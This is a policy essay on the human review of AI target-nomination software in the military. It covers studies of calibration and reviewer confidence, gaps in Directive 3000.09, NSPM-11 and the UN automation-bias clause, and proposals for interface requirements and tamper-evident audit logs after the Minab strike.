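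*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes systems that abstain when their confidence is low, but does not test one on people. Abstaining at a fixed score could also go badly wrong. Lee and Tok's software let users choose a threshold and see the model's record above it. In their example, the model was right on only 55 percent of cases that scored above 60 percent. A user who saw that record would have good reason to choose a different threshold, or not to rely on the score at all.

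### From volunteers to targeting staff

The proof about alignment applies to targeting as much as to medicine, because it depends only on how often labels are right at each combination of human and machine confidence. The remedy is harder to apply. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's reanalysis used three levels of human confidence and eight bands of machine confidence, and ignored any combination with fewer than 30 judgments. To get 30 checked nominations in each of the 24 combinations, an army would need at least 720. The roughly 140 random checks that are enough to measure overall accuracy would provide an average of about six per combination. With two levels of human confidence and two bands of machine confidence, the same checks would provide an average of about 35.

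Feedback is the largest difference between these experiments and military review. Volunteers in the study by Marusich and colleagues learned the answer seconds after each decision. The 2026 theory shows that alignment makes it easier to learn when to follow a machine. With three levels of human confidence and ten machine scores, a reviewer would have to learn three cut-offs instead of the right response to each of 30 combinations. But Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume that she finds out the truth whatever she decides, just as a trader can watch the price of a stock she did not buy. Rejected nominations mostly drop out of an army's record, so a reviewer who rejects too many labels in haze may never learn of her mistake.

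Targeting staff may have more time for each decision than some of the volunteers did. The volunteers who drove robots took about an hour to complete 100 trials, or 36 seconds per trial, which is less time than a reviewer would have even at Maven's reported capacity. But the volunteers had all the information they needed in front of them, whereas a targeting reviewer may have to find out who now uses a building.

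The stakes were also tiny. A correct guess in the card game earned a bonus of 12 pence, and the best novices judging blood cells could win four dollars. Fear of killing civilians might make a reviewer examine the evidence more carefully, while fear of missing a rocket launcher might make her defer to the machine. These studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

Most of the studies also counted every mistake equally. Suppose that in 100 decisions a new display cuts missed targets from 10 to 5 but raises wrong approvals from 10 to 13. Accuracy improves from 80 to 82 percent, but if a missed target counts as one unit of harm and a wrong approval as nine, total harm rises from 100 units to 122. Researchers who reported only accuracy would recommend the more harmful display.

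The reviewer in the example should also decide differently if wrongly approving a civilian building is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting a military one. She should then approve a nomination only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. Neither of the software's scores reaches that level, so the software alone would not justify any approvals. Her own confidence would not either, since only 89 percent of the buildings she is confident about are military. Using both, she can approve the 80 buildings that have the higher score and a photograph that fits, because 95 percent of them are military. The other four are civilian, and neither the score nor the photograph shows which ones they are.

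## The Pentagon directive and the UN draft text: what rules require an interface to show

Armies could give reviewers most of the information that helped people in these experiments, but few rules require them to. Rules on military AI usually require a human to take part in the decision but don't specify what that person must see. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, does set some requirements for the interface. The department first issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023.

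### What the directive requires of a screen

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires an interface to be easy for trained operators to understand and to give them "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

A screen could meet all three requirements and still mislead its operator. If the Air Force program's screen had a green light marked "operating normally", a box marked "missile, 90 percent" and a working off switch, a trained operator would understand all of it, but only one identification in four would be right. A lawyer might argue, on a strict reading, that software working outside its tested conditions is not operating normally and that the status light should show this. The directive allows that reading but does not require it.

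Another clause comes closer to requiring provenance information. It calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. But those personnel could be engineers, so a developer could document a target database thoroughly without the reviewer learning that the entry for one building dates from 2013.

The testing clauses are stronger: they require realistic tests of weapon systems, including against enemies who take countermeasures, and they require the armed services to watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests. Testers who followed these clauses might have caught the failure that Simpson described, if they had thought to include overhead views. But none of the clauses mentions calibration, so a program could pass on its accuracy even if its confidence scores were a poor guide to how often the system was right.

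The directive also relies on training, not the display, to tell operators about a system's limits. That works for limits that stay the same, but when developers retrain a model overnight, as Maven's developers reportedly did in 2022, a course the operator took months earlier can't cover the new version.

The strike on the school in Minab shows another gap in the directive, which is meant to prevent "unintended engagements". It defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The planners apparently did intend to hit that building, which they thought was a naval facility. One could argue that they never intended to hit a school, but the definition fits a stray missile better than a strike based on an outdated record.

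### Whether it reaches software that only nominates

The directive covers semi-autonomous weapon systems, in which an operator selects the targets. Its definition includes weapons that identify potential targets, point them out to operators or prioritize selected targets. An armed drone that draws a box around a launcher for its pilot therefore has to meet the interface requirements.

However, the directive covers only weapon systems. It probably wouldn't apply if an American command used a database that rates people, as Lavender reportedly did. Maven is harder to classify, because staff can go from a detection to a strike order in the same program. Lawyers could disagree about whether it is part of the weapons it directs or an intelligence tool.

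Semi-autonomous weapons, which leave target selection to a human, are also exempt from the directive's most demanding review. Before the Pentagon fields most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the interface is understandable and that someone is monitoring changes in the operating environment and the input data. The exemption makes sense if the human's judgment is a real safeguard, but that depends partly on the interface the officials would have examined.

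CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, and that it should extend to the software that selects targets and directs force. But the paper's proposed definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would still exclude software that sends every nomination to a human. Applying the interface requirements to any software that proposes targets, however autonomous, would be a more direct fix.

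The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No updated text appears to be public. An article in Just Security recommends using the update to tighten definitions, since people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

The memorandum applies to AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies, so it covers Maven whether or not Maven is a weapon. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. The Air Force program lacked this robustness, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell a reviewer when a program lacks it. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods, which could include calibration.

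### The UN clause on automation bias

A UN expert group has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The group's provisional text of May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, directs states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

Because the clause says "or", a state could choose only to mitigate automation bias, and could do so with an afternoon's lecture. Detecting it would take much more. The state would have to find wrong nominations that reviewers approved, then establish what was on the reviewers' screens. If nothing on the screen suggested a mistake, a careful officer would have approved the nomination too, and the problem would be missing information rather than automation bias. Nobody could detect automation bias reliably without records,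 which the clause doesn't mention.

The clause may never apply to nominations in any case, because the group's subject is autonomous weapons and not decision-support systems.

The future of the UN draft text is also undecided. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. The convention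 works by consensus, so a single state can block a specific interface duty, and general wording like the automation-bias clause is more likely to stay in.

The nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, does cover people who approve nominations. Its provision G urges states to train those who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. Kahn and colleagues likewise regard automation bias as mainly a matter of human factors and training. But even an officer trained to ask about a record's age still needs to be given its date.

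The table shows what each text requires for an individual nomination.

| Text | Stated uncertainty | Calibration evidence | Provenance | Warning about unfamiliar inputs | Record of what the reviewer saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | No, but requires realistic testing | Partly: auditable data sources | No, but services must monitor for changed conditions | No, but services must collect some system data |
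| NSPM-11 | No | No, but orders standard testing methods | No | No | No |
| Political Declaration, provision G | No | No | No | No | No |
| UN clause on automation bias | No | No | No | No | Not expressly |

Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It covers AI across defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. One of the principles behind it is that the relevant people must be able to understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in ways for them to do so. Because this principle covers outputs, it comes closer than provision G to regulating what an interface shows. On its own, it doesn't specify whether a reviewer needs a score, a date or a list of sources to understand the label "rocket launcher".

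The Red Cross's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, and is mainly concerned with preserving human judgment. The submission can influence what states agree to, but it does not bind them.

### Arguments over specific duties

The US intelligence directives on sourcing show that an agency can write detailed rules about what its readers must be told. People disagree about whether targeting software needs similar rules.

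One argument for specific display requirements is that an inspector can check whether they are met. If a rule required every nomination of a building to show when someone last confirmed how the building was used, the inspector could open 100 saved nominations and count how many showed the date. Inspectors who disagreed about whether a screen was "readily understandable" would have no comparable way to settle it.

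A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, suggests that general guidance has a weak effect. The GAO questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the department's responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not rules. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although the tenets encourage it. Ten projects, some at an early stage, can't represent the rest, but it is worrying that officials so close to a project did not know whether it would be monitored.

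Accountability is another reason for a display requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the accountability problems of autonomous weapons. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, explains that US law holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI. It is fair to blame a commander who approves a target despite a clear warning, but much less fair if the warning was in a database that the software never searched. A display requirement would make someone answerable for that omission.

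Wolf's reading of the duty to verify implies that the duty already covers the design of the display. If so, a specific rule would only spell out what Article 57 requires of states.

The main objection to such rules is speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says a revised American targeting doctrine suggests that the pace of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The military approved the doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and CSIS argues that indefinite caution carries its own risk, because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine. But Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the current American approach was like sprinting with scissors.

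The objection is more persuasive against a duty to investigate every doubt, which could take an analyst hours, than against a duty to display information the software already has, such as a date or a model version. An interface rule could also let a commander waive a required field when the military need is urgent, as long as the system recorded who did so and when. The directive already lets the deputy secretary of defense waive senior review under the same condition of urgency.

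Secrecy is a weaker objection to the duty itself, because a government can publish a rule that every nomination must show the number of original sources without publishing the number for any target. The Pentagon has kept even the new doctrine from the public, although it is unclassified. Checking compliance would be harder, since outsiders could not do it and a cleared inspector from outside the chain of command would have to.

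Technology changes quickly enough to make a badly written rule obsolete. For example, requiring temperature scaling would have locked in a method that fails under distribution shift. A rule could instead require the screen to show how often similar nominations had proved right in the current area, which would work with any model. The annual reviews of the directive that the White House has ordered should also help.

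The most serious objection is that required fields can give false assurance. A screen with every required field can still mislead, for example when a reviewer resets a "last checked" date without looking at the building's use. More fields can also make the important one harder to notice. Hehir (2026) warns in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that AI systems already produce more data than people can process. At Minab, commanders reportedly approved targets despite warnings in the database.

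Besides listing required fields, the rule should therefore require an army to show that its reviewers catch errors with the display it uses, for example by planting known errors in their normal work. If reviewers caught nearly all of them, the army would have little reason to add more fields. If they missed most, it would have to change the display, the workload or the training, even if every required field was present.

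### The September hearing and what followed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on AI targeting. Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure human control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Pentagon's usual answer does not address their concern. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and AI does not. That can be true even when the human had no way to notice a mistake. Speed is only part of the problem. An officer with one minute has a good reason to stop if the screen shows "function last confirmed 2013", while an officer with an hour but no date may study the building's coordinates carefully and still approve.

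The best-documented measures since the hearing concern organisation and purchasing. On 30 September Hegseth ordered a plan for a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027, with a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. That authority could bring realistic tests forward, but it would also let the organisation that wants a system judge whether it works. The House has no matching provision, and it is uncertain whether the final law will include one.

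Congress could still examine interfaces, and its committees could begin by asking for a sample of screens. Wilbanks and Chappell's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), published in July, said that members were taking steps to regulate military AI but that important gaps remained. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's *Questions for Congress* (2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI targeting and protections for civilians. Democrats will take control of the committees in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). More than 120 Democrats had already asked the Pentagon about Maven's role at Minab.

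### Auditing a reviewer's record after a strike

Investigators can't examine those screens unless the military saves them. The Pentagon can't always tell whether a strike involved AI, and Hehir notes that it said it couldn't tell when asked about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent requirement for target nominations, so an investigator might be able to learn which model helped write a targeting program but not which model proposed a target.

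For each nomination, the system would need to save:

- the model version, label, score and cut-off
- the images and source records, with their dates
- the screen as the reviewer saw it, including any warnings
- the panels the reviewer opened, and for how long
- the decision, the stated reason and the time
- the version of the file that went to the commander

The system has to save what the reviewer saw on the screen because databases change. If someone corrected the Minab entry the day after the strike, an investigator who opened it a week later would read "school" and wonder how anyone could have approved the strike.

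Storage is not a serious obstacle. At 10 megabytes per nomination, 5,000 nominations a day would take up 50 gigabytes, or about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on a few ordinary disks.

The records also have to be hard to alter. A common method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code that changes completely if anyone changes the file. The system computes each record's code from the record and the previous code together:

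$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is record number $i$, $h_i$ is its code, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data. If someone later deletes a warning from record 200, its code and every code after it change. The person could hide this by recomputing those codes, so the system should send the latest code each day to an office outside the command, such as an inspector general's. The recomputed codes would not match the office's copy. This method can reveal later changes, but it can't show that a record was true when the system made it.

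With such a record, investigators could trace where the process failed. In a case like Minab, they would check whether the analyst's 2019 note was available to the software, whether the screen showed it, whether the reviewer opened it, and whether it reached the commander. If the software never searched for the note, the fault lies with those who designed or connected the systems. If the reviewer read and reported the note but the commander's version left it out, the record would show that the reviewer did the job properly.

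Investigators should use time logs to compare how long a reviewer spent on a mistaken target with how long the same reviewer spent on others. If the reviewer spent 15 seconds on the school and 15 seconds on each of 300 other targets that day, investigators should look at the workload and the orders rather than assume carelessness. The record must also include strikes that went well. If 40 of 50 mistaken strikes carried a warning, investigators would need to know whether 80 percent of all targets carried it too.

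Investigators know how the strike ended, which makes the error look more obvious than it was. To correct for this, they could mix the saved screen with 30 others and show the set to 20 officers who don't know which target was misidentified. If 18 of them approve the school as a target, the display probably gave too little reason to reject it. If only three do, the original reviewer missed something most colleagues would have noticed, or was under pressure that the test didn't reproduce.

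Logging also has drawbacks. Reviewers can open a panel without reading it, and those who know about the log may open every panel for a second to protect themselves. They may also hesitate to record doubts about a target that their commander wants to strike. Restricting the logs to investigators and safety staff, and keeping them out of routine performance ratings, would reduce both problems.

The military would also have to let someone independent read the records. Pentagon leaders reportedly decided to withhold the Minab report until after the November elections, and a complete log would not have prevented that. A law could require the Pentagon to tell Congress, within a fixed time after a mistaken strike, whether there was information that could have stopped it, whether the screen showed that information and whether the reviewer opened it. Those answers would rarely reveal an intelligence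 source.
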